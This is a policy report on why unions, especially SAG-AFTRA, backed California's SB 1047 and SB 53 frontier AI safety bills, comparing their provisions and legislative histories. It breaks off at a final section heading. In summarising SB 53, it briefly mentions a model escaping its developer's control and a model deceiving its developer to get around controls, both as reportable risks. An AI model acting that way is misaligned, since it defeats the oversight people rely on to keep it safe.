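# Union support for California's frontier AI safety bills SB 1047 and SB 53

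## The two bills and how California decides on them

In 2024 and 2025 the California Legislature passed two bills on the dangers of the most powerful AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, carried both, and labor unions backed both. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the signing made California the first state with a statute specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI. Union support alone cannot explain the different outcomes, since both bills had it, but it may still have mattered. Judging whether it did requires knowing what else changed, starting with the bills.

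### Which models, which harms

A frontier model is one of the most powerful general-purpose AI models, the kind that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT. Because "powerful" is hard to define in law, both bills used the computing power used to train a model as a stand-in. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff paper for a hearing on 11 September 2025, explains that AI has improved mostly because developers put more resources into training, so the most capable models at any moment are generally those trained with the most computation.

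Both bills set a threshold of more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, a one followed by 26 zeros. SB 1047 defined a computing cluster as linked machines with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that capacity, running at full theoretical speed, would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the threshold. Real training runs take longer because they fall short of theoretical speed.

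SB 1047 also required the computing to be worth more than $100 million at average cloud prices. SB 53 has no cost test, but its heavier duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Johnson wrote in *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, a short guide for the news site CalMatters, that only companies of that size must comply. But the statute also requires smaller developers that cross the computing threshold to publish a basic transparency report, report serious incidents and refrain from punishing whistleblowers, although the civil penalty for missing a report applies only to large developers.

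The harms in question were disasters. SB 1047 called them "critical harms" and listed four kinds:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with mass casualties
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage
- damage on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does what would be a serious crime if a person did it
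- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

SB 53 uses the term "catastrophic risk," which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a weapon of the same four types, act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft, or escape the control of its developer or user. SB 53 specifies the number of casualties, which SB 1047 had left undefined, doubles the damage threshold, and drops SB 1047's open-ended fourth category.

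The Assembly committee's analysis acknowledges that the likelihood of such events is disputed. The evidence it cites is suggestive, and some of it is more relevant than the rest. In 2022, researchers altered an AI system for drug design so that it rewarded toxicity, and within six hours it had generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents, but that system was a specialised tool far too small to meet either bill's threshold. A classroom exercise at MIT is more relevant. Students without specialised training got chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour, along with protocols for making them, though producing a pathogen is much harder than identifying one.

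Neither bill's definition covers lost jobs, lower pay, surveillance at work or the copying of an actor's voice, although the committee's analysis mentions labor displacement among the "systemic" risks of frontier models. Apart from a few provisions on whistleblowers and on a public computing project, a union that backed SB 1047 or SB 53 was therefore supporting a bill outside its usual business.

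### The final texts compared

The table below compares the version of SB 1047 that went to Newsom with the enacted SB 53. The text of SB 1047 comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), and the text of SB 53 comes from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who was covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost; also those who fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing over $10 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning; most duties fall only on those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
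| Before training | Cybersecurity protections, a written safety and security protocol, and reasonable care against unreasonable risks of critical harm | No step tied to the start of training; large developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" on how they manage catastrophic risk |
| Before release | Assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep test records that outsiders could replicate, add safeguards; no release if an unreasonable risk remained | Publish a transparency report; large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk; no ban on release |
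| Shutdown capability | Ability to halt training and every copy under the developer's control | None |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None; the framework must describe how the developer uses outside assessors |
| Incident reports | To the Attorney General within 72 hours | To the state Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; to a suitable authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
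| Whistleblower protection | Employees, including corporate officers, and contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical harms | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Liability and penalties | Up to 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat, 30% for later ones; also damages and court orders | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
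| CalCompute | 14-member consortium to plan a public computing cluster, with labor organisations among the groups eligible for seats | The same, with three seats reserved for labor organisations |

The main difference between the bills is that SB 1047 would have made developers liable for failing to take reasonable care, while SB 53 requires them to disclose how they manage risk. If a model had caused a disaster under SB 1047, a court would have judged whether the developer had behaved reasonably by weighing the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it had followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of rival developers, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. SB 53 requires large developers to explain their approach to ten topics, from security for unreleased models to the risks of using a model inside the company, but the Assembly committee's analysis notes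 that the bill sets no particular standards for these explanations. A company that sets itself lax rules and publishes them honestly seems to comply, provided it follows them, because failing to follow its own framework is a violation.

SB 1047 would also have allowed larger civil penalties than SB 53. For a model at SB 1047's $100 million cost threshold, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, and it would have risen with the model's cost. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million regardless of the model's size.

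The bills differ in which incidents developers must report, as well as in the deadline. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to report the theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work) if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if no one had yet been harmed. Under SB 53, a developer must report such a theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. SB 53 still requires a report of one kind of incident even if no one is harmed, when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

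SB 1047 would also have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model, keep records on them for seven years and be able to cut them off. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's regulations on audits and on which models the law covered. SB 53 has no rules for cluster operators and no such board. Only the Legislature can change its threshold, by amending the law, with yearly advice from the state Department of Technology.

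The CalCompute provisions were the only part of either bill that gave labor organisations a formal role. SB 1047 reserved no place for them on its Board of Frontier Models. Under both bills, the CalCompute consortium had to operate under labor law, analyse the state's technology workforce and recommend ways to give priority to existing public employees in running the cluster. Neither version of CalCompute could start until the state budget funded it. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

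### From introduction to the governor's desk

A California bill must pass the 40-member Senate and the 80-member Assembly before it goes to the governor. The legislator who introduces a bill and guides it through the legislature is its author. Outside organisations, called sponsors, often propose the idea, help with the wording and lobby for the bill. No union sponsored SB 1047 or SB 53. The sponsors of SB 53 were Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI; the Secure AI Project; and Economic Security California Action, an advocacy group on economic policy. Encode and Economic Security California also sponsored SB 1047, together with the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit.

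A new bill waits about 30 days before one or more policy committees in the house where it began consider its substance. Micheli (2024) estimates in *CA Legislative Explainer* that a fiscal committee then reviews the cost of about 80 percent of bills. Bills that would cost the state a significant sum go onto the fiscal committee's "suspense file", a list of bills that the committee later decides on in one sitting, and many go no further. Each of Wiener's bills went onto that list twice, once in each house, and came off it each time. The sums were small for a state budget. For SB 53, the state Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the staff paper for the final Senate vote.

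Legislative staff write an analysis of a bill for each committee hearing and each floor vote. It describes the bill and lists the organisations that have filed a position of support, opposition, or "oppose unless amended". The last commits an organisation to drop its opposition if the bill's author makes the changes it wants. These lists are the best evidence of which organisations supported or opposed the bills, but they have two weaknesses.

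One limitation of the support lists is that they don't weight supporters. The Senate's September 2025 list for SB 53 has 48 names, three of them labor bodies, and the state labor federation gets one line, the same as a university research lab.

Timing also matters, since the Assembly committee warned in its September analysis that some organisations might not have had time to revise their positions after the latest amendments. That analysis lists the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, as "oppose unless amended", while the Senate paper, which staff verified on 9 September, lists both as simply opposed. The Assembly analysis also lists the Chamber of Progress, another industry group, as an opponent, but the Senate paper omits it.

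A bill that passes committee goes to a floor vote. An ordinary bill needs 21 votes in the Senate, according to the California State Senate's *How a Bill Becomes Law in California*, and 41 in the Assembly. These are majorities of all members, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote. The second house then repeats the process. If it changes the bill, as the Assembly did with both SB 1047 and SB 53, the first house must vote again on the changed text.

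The governor can sign a bill, veto it or let it become law without a signature. The City of Cupertino's *How a Bill Becomes Law in California* lists a deadline of 12 days ordinarily and 30 days for the many bills that arrive when the session ends. SB 1047 and SB 53 both arrived at the end of a session. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 20 days after it reached him and signed SB 53 after six.

The Legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The California Budget & Policy Center's *How California Policies Are Made* calls overrides "extremely rare". Neither house voted on one for SB 1047, which had received 48 votes in the Assembly, six short of two-thirds. The Legislature works in two-year sessions, and the session that passed SB 1047 ended in 2024. Wiener therefore had to start again with a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025, and every organisation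 had to decide again whether to take a position.

### The unions

Five labor bodies appear in this report. SAG-AFTRA represents about 160,000 actors, broadcasters and other performers across the United States. The Service Employees International Union (SEIU) has nearly two million members, many of them in health care, public services, and building cleaning and security; SEIU California is its state body. The California Federation of Labor Unions, AFL-CIO (the Federation) is the umbrella organization for more than 1,300 unions in the state and lobbies for them in Sacramento. The United Food and Commercial Workers represents people who work in grocery stores, meatpacking and food processing. The Iron Workers put up the steel frames of buildings and bridges and place the reinforcing bars in concrete. Their locals in the state act together through the District Council of Iron Workers of the State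 of California and Vicinity. Because the Federation is made up of other unions, adding the memberships together would count some people twice.

### Timeline, February 2024 to September 2025

The dates for SB 1047 come from the bill history on the legislative tracker LegiPlex, and information on the August 2024 amendments comes from Tech Policy Press. The dates for SB 53 come from LegiScan's *CA SB53*, and the date of the Working Group's report comes from the Assembly committee's analysis.

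| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| 2 April 2024 | Senate Judiciary Committee approves it |
| 23 April 2024 | Senate Governmental Organization Committee approves it |
| 16 May 2024 | Senate Appropriations Committee approves it |
| 21 May 2024 | Senate passes it |
| 18 June 2024 | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee approves it |
| 2 July 2024 | Assembly Judiciary Committee approves it |
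| 15 August 2024 | Assembly Appropriations Committee approves it with major amendments |
| 28 August 2024 | Assembly passes it |
| 29 August 2024 | Senate agrees to the Assembly's changes |
| 9 September 2024 | SB 1047 reaches Newsom |
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| 7 January 2025 | Wiener introduces SB 53 |
| 25 March 2025 | Senate Governmental Organization Committee approves it |
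| 8 April 2025 | Senate Judiciary Committee approves it |
| 23 May 2025 | Senate Appropriations Committee approves it |
| 28 May 2025 | Senate passes it |
| 17 June 2025 | The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models publishes its final report |
| 1 July 2025 | Assembly Judiciary Committee approves SB 53 |
| 16 July 2025 | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee approves it |
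| 29 August 2025 | Assembly Appropriations Committee approves it with amendments |
| 5 September 2025 | Assembly amends it for the last time |
| 11 September 2025 | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee approves the amended bill |
| 12 September 2025 | Assembly passes it |
| 13 September 2025 | Senate agrees to the Assembly's changes |
| 23 September 2025 | SB 53 reaches Newsom |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |

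## Why the actors' union backed SB 1047

SAG-AFTRA backed SB 1047 after a long fight over AI copies of its members' faces and voices. Film and television actors struck for 118 days in 2023, and AI was perhaps the biggest obstacle to a settlement, according to *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill* (Lovely, 2024), a report in The Verge. Many screen actors feared that digital replicas, AI-generated copies of a performer's voice or likeness, would take work from the people they copied. The contract that ended the strike requires studios to get a performer's informed consent before making a replica and to pay for using it.

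A union contract binds only the companies that sign it. KFI AM 640's *Newsom Signs Bills to Protect Hollywood Actors from AI* (2024) reports that thousands of video game performers, who supply voices and recorded movement, went on strike in late July 2024 because the union and the game companies could not agree on AI. That September the union announced that agreements with AI protections covered 80 games, but it was still bargaining company by company.

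SAG-AFTRA lobbied for AI laws in Congress and in several states. *Here are the bills the union is supporting*, a list in its magazine for late 2023, has seven entries. Together, the bills would have required consent for replicas and labels on AI-made material, outlawed sharing faked intimate images, and denied New York film tax credits to productions that used AI to displace workers. In California, the union's main concern in 2024 was a pair of bills on replicas. AB 2602 restricts contract terms that let a company use a replica in place of the performer's own work, and AB 1836 requires the estate's consent to replicate a dead performer. Nothing on the 2023 list concerned biological weapons, which the union took up in September 2024 when it backed SB 1047.

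### The letter to Newsom

While SB 1047 and the replica bills were awaiting Governor Newsom's decision, SAG-AFTRA wrote to ask him to sign SB 1047. Lovely published the letter on 11 September 2024, along with letters from the National Organization for Women, a feminist group with around 500,000 members, and Fund Her, a political action committee that helps elect progressive women in California.

The union told Newsom that it "knows all too well the potential dangers that AI poses", and cited pornographic deepfakes made of its members without their consent and the theft of their likenesses. It also said SB 1047 would require developers to test whether their models could cause disasters, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or the development of bioweapons, and to guard against them. It said policymakers had a responsibility to protect "our members and the public", and called the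 bill "a measured first step".

SB 1047 covered only disasters, such as a bioweapon attack, and would have done nothing about the theft of a performer's face. The union's letter is therefore more naturally read as an argument about timing than as a claim that the bill would solve its members' problems. Performers had met the harms of AI earlier than most people, when few laws dealt with them, and the union did not want the government to be equally late for something worse. The two women's groups made a similar argument more openly, with social media as their example. Fund Her's founder, Valerie McGinty, told Lovely that social media had done children harm that was hard to reverse, and that she did not want to be "stuck playing catch up again".

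The misuse of image and voice generators is good evidence that companies will release AI tools before anyone has worked out the protections. It is much weaker evidence that a frontier model could help someone build a weapon, and actors have no special knowledge of that question. Supporters outside the AI industry had to rely on experts. The women's groups cited warnings from people at the forefront of AI, and the Hollywood figures who wrote to Newsom two weeks later cited an open letter from more than 110 current and former employees of the leading AI companies.

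### From 10 to 24 September

The union made its support public on 10 September, the day before its letter appeared in The Verge, with a post on X calling on its members to support the bill. By Lovely's count, at least 11 of them did so on their own accounts over the next two weeks, including Joseph Gordon-Levitt, Mark Ruffalo, Alyssa Milano, Piper Perabo and Sean Astin, who sat on the union's national board.

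Newsom signed the two replica bills at the union's Los Angeles headquarters on 17 September. He was joined by President Fran Drescher, Secretary-Treasurer Joely Fisher and Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator and most senior executive. In SAG-AFTRA's published account of the visit, Drescher and Crabtree-Ireland thank the governor warmly but do not mention SB 1047. Newsom told the Los Angeles Times that he had still not decided on that bill, and he sounded doubtful about it in an interview at a technology conference that week.

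The open letter came a week later, on 24 September. More than 125 actors, directors, producers and musicians had signed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024). Besides the three people in the headline, they included Shonda Rhimes, Ava DuVernay, Pedro Pascal and Judd Apatow. They thanked Newsom for the replica bills. SB 1047, however, was "not about protecting artists" but about protecting everyone, they wrote. They accused the bill's "billionaire opponents" of dismissing as fantasy a danger that many of the industry's own engineers took seriously. They also asked Newsom to let California set an example for the rest of the country, in a passage that MLex's *California AI safety bill should be signed* (2024) reproduces.

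Much of the letter's appeal to Newsom was personal. The signatories told him, "We voted for you," and said they wanted to keep believing he would stand up for more than "a few Silicon Valley giants". Hamill, Milano and Rhimes had also backed him when opponents tried to recall him from office in 2021, and Abrams had given $32,400 to his 2022 campaign.

Fisher, Drescher and Crabtree-Ireland signed the celebrities' letter of 24 September as individuals, as did 12 members of the national board, including Astin and Rosie O'Donnell. Other signatories held no union office. SAG-AFTRA as an organisation had sent its own letter and made its own appeal on X two weeks earlier, and the National Organization for Women's *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill* also treats the two letters as separate appeals. A president's signature is a good sign of where the leadership stood,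 but it is little evidence of what the 160,000 members thought, and Lovely's reporting doesn't suggest that anyone asked them to vote on the bill.

Astin also published his own long letter to Newsom that afternoon. In it, he mentioned his recent master's degree in public administration and argued that the state still needed SB 1047, whatever else the governor had signed.

The union itself signed a different letter that day. Transparency Coalition (2024), a group that campaigns for openness about AI, reported that SAG-AFTRA had joined it and others in urging Newsom to sign AB 2013, a bill about the data that developers use to train AI models. Training data matters directly to performers, whose recorded work can end up in it. SB 1047, which the union's leaders lobbied for under their own names that day, was much less closely tied to members' interests.

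### How far outside its usual business

Lovely reported that SB 1047 was the first AI bill not directly related to entertainment that the union had backed. At the time, the union's tracker of AI legislation listed 18 other federal and state bills, most of them about replicas, deepfakes and copyright.

A later edition, SAG-AFTRA's *GAPP AI Bills Report* (2024), lists SB 1047 alongside a Tennessee law that protects singers' voices, two Illinois laws on replicas, and a proposal in Congress to make AI developers disclose the copyrighted works they train on. (GAPP stands for government affairs and public policy.) SB 1047 is the only entry aimed at disasters with mass casualties, but the union's one-sentence description refers only to managing the risks of powerful models while supporting innovation.

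Two other entries in the tracker complicate the word "first". AB 1831, which Newsom signed on 29 September, outlaws child sexual abuse images made with AI. The Workforce of the Future Act, a bill in the US Senate, aimed to prepare workers in every field for AI and limit job displacement. Neither is confined to entertainment, but the union had already complained about AI being used to fake sexual images and replace workers. The workforce bill also went to committee only on 12 September, after the union had written to Newsom. The tracker is an incomplete record of the union's work, since it omits AB 2013.

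A slightly narrower version of Lovely's claim is true. SB 1047 seems to have been the first AI bill the union campaigned for that offered no specific benefit to performers.

### Testing the motives

One possible motive is solidarity with other workers, and Drescher came closest to expressing it. At the signing of the two replica bills, she said that AI threatened "workers in all fields, in all industries everywhere" and that society should adopt no technology without extreme caution about its long-term effect on humanity. SAG-AFTRA belongs to the AFL-CIO, the national federation of unions, and the service workers' union SEIU had endorsed SB 1047 before the actors did. But Drescher was celebrating the replica laws, and when the union's leaders talked about SB 1047 itself, they spoke of the whole public. Fisher told Lovely that she and her colleagues wanted Newsom to sign "for humanity and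 his legacy", which is a broader claim than labor solidarity and suits SB 1047 better.

There is more direct evidence that the leaders wanted a check on large technology companies. Fisher added that guardrails on "Big Tech" would not stifle innovation. Astin argued in his personal letter that SB 1047 was needed because no other bill sought to regulate the largest language models and the computing clusters of the "giant tech companies". The comedian Adam Conover, who posted a video for the bill, thought that most talk of a robot uprising was marketing, but that the billionaires in charge of AI were creating real risks and doing too little about them. Someone with this view can support SB 1047 without believing much of the case about catastrophes, which may partly explain why the coalition grew so wide. Christian Nunes, the president of the National Organization for Women, told Lovely that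 she saw the bill as part of a larger effort to hold these companies accountable.

SAG-AFTRA had opposed technology companies before on an issue other than AI. Its members include broadcast journalists and news writers, and it had backed one of two California proposals to make platforms such as Google and Meta help pay for local journalism. Newsom helped kill both in August 2024 through what Lovely calls a backroom deal with Google. Lovely also thought SB 1047's supporters probably valued it as a precedent. Companies in the United States were then developing AI under little more than voluntary commitments, so any group that expected to want binding rules later had a reason to help pass the first of them. Neither point proves what the union's leaders were thinking, but both make this motive more plausible.

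Fear of losing work runs through the union's politics on AI, but it explains less of the union's support for SB 1047 than one might expect. At a May 2024 event for other AI bills, one speaker warned that without regulation workers would lose their jobs, their incomes and, just as important, their agency (SAG-AFTRA, 2024). Some members raised the same fear when supporting SB 1047. Mark Ruffalo and Frances Fisher, an actor on the union's negotiating committee, were among those who posted in support, according to The Daily Dot's *Hollywood calls on Newsom to sign latest California AI bill* (2024). Ruffalo's post mentioned stolen jobs alongside terrorist attacks and deepfakes.

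SB 1047 would not have stopped studios from replacing actors. Joely Fisher argued that the bill would leave innovation alone, though an opponent might suspect that the real plan was to slow job losses by slowing the biggest developers. Job fears are a good explanation of why actors were paying attention to AI, but they don't explain well why actors chose this bill.

The remaining explanation is the members' own conviction. Jason George, a *Grey's Anatomy* actor who sat on the national board and had negotiated with the studios over AI while helping to end the 2023 strike, explained it most fully. He told Lovely that performers were "the canaries in the coal mine" and had learned early how much AI was going to change. He said he was not afraid of AI and only wanted guardrails on it. He also argued from the risk of catastrophe, comparing Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who left Google to speak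 freely about the technology's risks, with the anguished physicist in the film *Oppenheimer*.

It is harder to say how many of the others had thought it through. A person in touch with the celebrity supporters, whom Lovely does not name, said that one of the signatories had written the open letter and that many had read the entire bill and formed opinions on particular sections. This person was evidently close to the campaign and would have wanted the signatories to look serious. The bill's sponsors were also recruiting creators and influencers through a web page, *Help spread the word!*, which offered them talking points, a draft script and comments on their videos. Nothing on the page shows that any actor took up the offer. Still, the page is a reason not to treat each celebrity post as independent evidence of conviction, though campaigns routinely help supporters with wording and those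 who get that help may be sincere.

Conviction and distrust of the technology companies explain nearly everything said by the people who gave their reasons at length, especially George and Astin. Their distrust came from their union experience. Crabtree-Ireland and Drescher signed the open letter, but the statements that the press and the union published from them that month are about the replica bills, so their reasons for supporting SB 1047 have to be inferred from the union's letter.

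### Whether the union came too late

SAG-AFTRA wrote to Newsom after the Legislature had finished its seven months of work on SB 1047. Lovely counted the union among the latest groups to weigh in. The union's support came too late to win votes in the Legislature or to resist the major amendments the Assembly made in August.

On 7 August, union representatives met several legislators in Sacramento and attended a joint Assembly hearing on AI and workers, where Astin testified for the union about consent, pay and control over replicas. SAG-AFTRA (2024) reported that they discussed AI bills, but its account of the trip does not mention SB 1047, which the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved eight days later. At the end of August, Crabtree-Ireland welcomed the passage of AB 2602, which he called "one of our top legislative priorities" (Los Angeles Times, *SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of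 California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas*, 2024). After AB 1836 passed the same week, the union called both replica bills top legislative priorities in a statement on its website.

The union also put more effort into the replica bills than into SB 1047. Jodi Long, a union vice president, had testified in the Senate for AB 1836, and Crabtree-Ireland credited Fisher's approaches to the governor's office with helping to secure his approval of the replica bills. For SB 1047, the union wrote a letter and posted an appeal, and the rest of the support came from individuals.

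Union leaders do not seem to have answered this objection in public, but their timing could be defended. The union had two bills of its own moving through the legislature in the same weeks, and it would be expected to put those first. SB 1047 had also passed both houses comfortably without the actors, and the main obstacle was the governor. Newsom told the Los Angeles Times that the bill was one where the outcome depends on "who the last person on the call was". If he meant it, the union had a better chance of influencing him in September than in May.

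The union also took a risk by writing about SB 1047 when it did. It was still waiting for Newsom to sign the two bills it cared about most, and it pressed him on a third that much of the technology industry was fighting. Its leaders then signed the open letter a week after the replica bills became law, when signing could no longer help those bills. Lovely at first found it unclear how hard SAG-AFTRA would push, but by 24 September thought its support was much more than a marriage of convenience. That seems fair for the leaders, though the union itself did less.

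### The suspicion of a diversion

According to Lovely's unnamed source, some of the celebrity backers later felt that "Newsom has played them" by signing the replica bills with such fanfare at the union's headquarters. They thought the governor wanted the public to believe he had signed all the AI bills Hollywood cared about, so that he could veto the "big one" more quietly.

The source added that others disagreed and that many still trusted Newsom to do the right thing. George, for one, called himself a huge fan of the governor, said he was incredibly thankful for the two signatures, and asked for a third. Newsom's office said only that it would judge SB 1047 on its merits.

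The suspicion rests on one anonymous person's account of what unnamed others felt. Newsom's veto five days after the open letter is consistent with it, but would be just as consistent with his liking the replica bills and disliking SB 1047. The ceremony also has an ordinary explanation, because the union had worked for those two bills all year and governors commonly sign bills alongside the people who pushed for them. The suspicion has more substance when applied to the effect. Whether or not he planned it, the replica bills let Newsom be seen standing with actors on AI in the same month that he turned down their leaders on SB 1047.

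If the leaders felt tricked, the feeling did not last. In October 2025, Newsom signed SB 683, another law to protect performers' likenesses. Astin, by then president of SAG-AFTRA, and Crabtree-Ireland publicly thanked the governor, as TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action ‘Against AI Abuse’* reported.

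## What the state labor federation, SEIU and the Iron Workers supported in 2024 and 2025

SEIU California had publicly supported SB 1047 for almost three months when the actors wrote to Newsom. It was the only labor body among the 39 supporters listed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*, the staff paper for the hearing on 18 June 2024. Most of the others were AI start-ups, investors and AI safety groups, including student groups at Harvard and MIT. The Federation, the Iron Workers, the United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW) and SAG-AFTRA were not listed.

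By 29 September 2024, the day of the veto, the bill's sponsors had claimed the support of all five unions. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), a joint press release by the sponsors Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, lists the unions in the coalition alongside youth leaders and Hollywood artists. It does not include dates or details of what each union did.

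The Federation, the Iron Workers and UFCW therefore could have registered their positions at any time in a window of more than three months. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) lists three more staff analyses from that period, dated 1 July, 5 August and 21 August, and the unions may have registered at any of those stages. They may also have waited until the bill was on Newsom's desk, as the actors did. A position filed by mid-August could have reached legislators before the Assembly vote, but one taken in September could have influenced only the governor.

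The sponsors had an interest in making their coalition look broad, but the June list independently confirms SEIU's support, and SAG-AFTRA's own letter confirms its support. The Federation and the Iron Workers registered in favor of Wiener's next bill, so the claim about them is credible. UFCW's support is the least certain of the five because it rests on the press release alone. The release also uses the unions' everyday names, so "UFCW" could mean the national union, a state council or a local.

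### The 2025 lists

Three labor bodies registered support for SB 53: the Federation, SEIU California and the District Council of Iron Workers. All three appear on both September 2025 support lists, one from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection and the other from the Office of Senate Floor Analyses. This agreement is some evidence of their support, because the lists differ on many other names. For example, only the Assembly's list includes the AI company Anthropic, and only the Senate's includes the California Democratic Party.

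Senate staff verified their list of supporters on 9 September, so the three unions had registered their support by then, possibly much earlier. Amendments on 5 September had weakened the bill, for example by removing contractors from its whistleblower protections. The main letter of support in the Senate paper, from the bill's sponsors, still described the older version, in which companies reported incidents to the Attorney General. The unions may also have taken their positions before the amendments, and so endorsed a somewhat stronger bill than the one that passed.

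Neither SAG-AFTRA nor UFCW is on either list. They also did not sign the letter that Encode (2025) and 22 other groups sent to Newsom on 24 September, the day after the bill reached him, but no union did. The signatories were mostly organisations concerned with children, parents and privacy, and they argued that California should not repeat with AI the mistake it had made with social media, so the letter is weak evidence of what unions thought.

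Absence from a staff list is also weak evidence. SAG-AFTRA was missing from the June 2024 list but wrote to the governor that September. Unions had less time to do that in 2025, because Newsom signed SB 53 within a week of receiving it. *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53* (2025), a press release from Economic Security Project, includes unnamed "celebrities" among the bill's backers. This suggests that some well-known people had lent their names again, but it doesn't connect them with the actors' union. Neither union's absence from the lists shows that it changed its mind about regulating frontier AI, and the lists give no reason for the absence.

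No union registered opposition to either bill on these lists. In June 2024, SB 1047 had 21 opponents, two of which wanted amendments, and all of them represented businesses or business interests. The Assembly's September 2025 list for SB 53 has nine opponents of the same kind. The lists don't show which unions were neutral, because staff record only support and opposition. The California Teamsters are on neither SB 53 list, and they may have been neutral, busy with other matters, or content to let the Federation speak for labor.

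The table gives the earliest date that the evidence supports for each union.

| Union | Bill | Date | Form of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEIU California | SB 1047 | By 18 June 2024 | Registered position |
| Federation | SB 1047 | By 29 September 2024; not on the June list | Named by the sponsors |
| Iron Workers | SB 1047 | By 29 September 2024; not on the June list | Named by the sponsors |
| UFCW | SB 1047 | By 29 September 2024; not on the June list | Named by the sponsors |
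| SAG-AFTRA | SB 1047 | 10–11 September 2024 | Letter to the governor and public appeal to members |
| Federation | SB 53 | By 9 September 2025 | Registered position |
| SEIU California | SB 53 | By 9 September 2025 | Registered position |
| District Council of Iron Workers | SB 53 | By 9 September 2025 | Registered position |
| SAG-AFTRA | SB 53 | None | On neither September list |
| UFCW | SB 53 | None | On neither September list |

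### How much the unions put into it

Registering a position on a bill takes an organisation very little effort. Letters that argue a case, testimony and lobbying take more, and sponsorship takes the most.

In the session that produced SB 53, the Federation and SEIU California sponsored AB 288 with the Teamsters and the western section of the Boilermakers, a union of industrial metalworkers. The California Legislature's *AB 288* would let private-sector workers take complaints about union elections and unfair labor practices to a state board if the federal board failed to deal with them in time. It passed the Assembly 68 to 2. The Federation also had its own bill on AI in the workplace, SB 7. Both bills dealt with the core work of unions, unlike SB 53, which the Federation and SEIU left to advocacy groups to sponsor.

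Letters are harder to assess because committee staff quote only a few of those they receive, and the ones they quoted came from others. For SB 1047 in June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted two of the bill's sponsors and a coalition of labs and start-ups. For SB 53 it quoted Anthropic at length, while the Senate paper quoted a joint letter from the Secure AI Project, one of the sponsors, and groups that campaign on fairness in technology. The Federation, SEIU or the Iron Workers may well have sent letters giving their own reasons, but the papers legislators received did not include those reasons. The fullest account of why a union backed either bill is therefore the actors' letter of September 2024.

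Testimony would have been a stronger sign of commitment, but the Assembly privacy committee's rules left little room for it. At the hearing on 18 June 2024, which had SB 1047 on its agenda, the chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, allowed two witnesses on each side of a bill and gave each of them two minutes, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). Everyone else could give only a name, an affiliation and a position at the microphone. She applied the same limits to SB 53 on 11 September 2025, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). A union representative who did so at either hearing would have told the committee no more than the printed list did. Lobbying could have added a good deal more, but bill analyses don't record private meetings with legislators.

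The sponsors' publicity is indirect evidence of who was doing the visible work. In their press release on the veto, they offered journalists interviews with academics, former OpenAI employees, an advocate from the campaign group Accountable Tech and five people under the heading "SAG-AFTRA Leaders and Artists," but with nobody from SEIU, UFCW, the Iron Workers or the Federation. In the same release, Wiener praised the voices of Hollywood, women's groups and youth activists, and did not mention labor separately.

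A year later, the Economic Security Project thanked "AI companies, researchers, celebrities, and civil society groups" for their support of SB 53. The last category may include unions, but in 2024 the sponsors had named them individually. The Assembly staff summary of SB 53 mentions labor explicitly, describing the bill's backers as a coalition of civil society, labor and AI safety groups, plus Anthropic. Press releases are written for reporters, who are probably more interested in an actor or an AI company than in a labor federation. The staff summary was written for legislators, many of whom care what the Federation thinks, so labor's support may have helped the bill mainly with them.

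### Three seats out of fourteen

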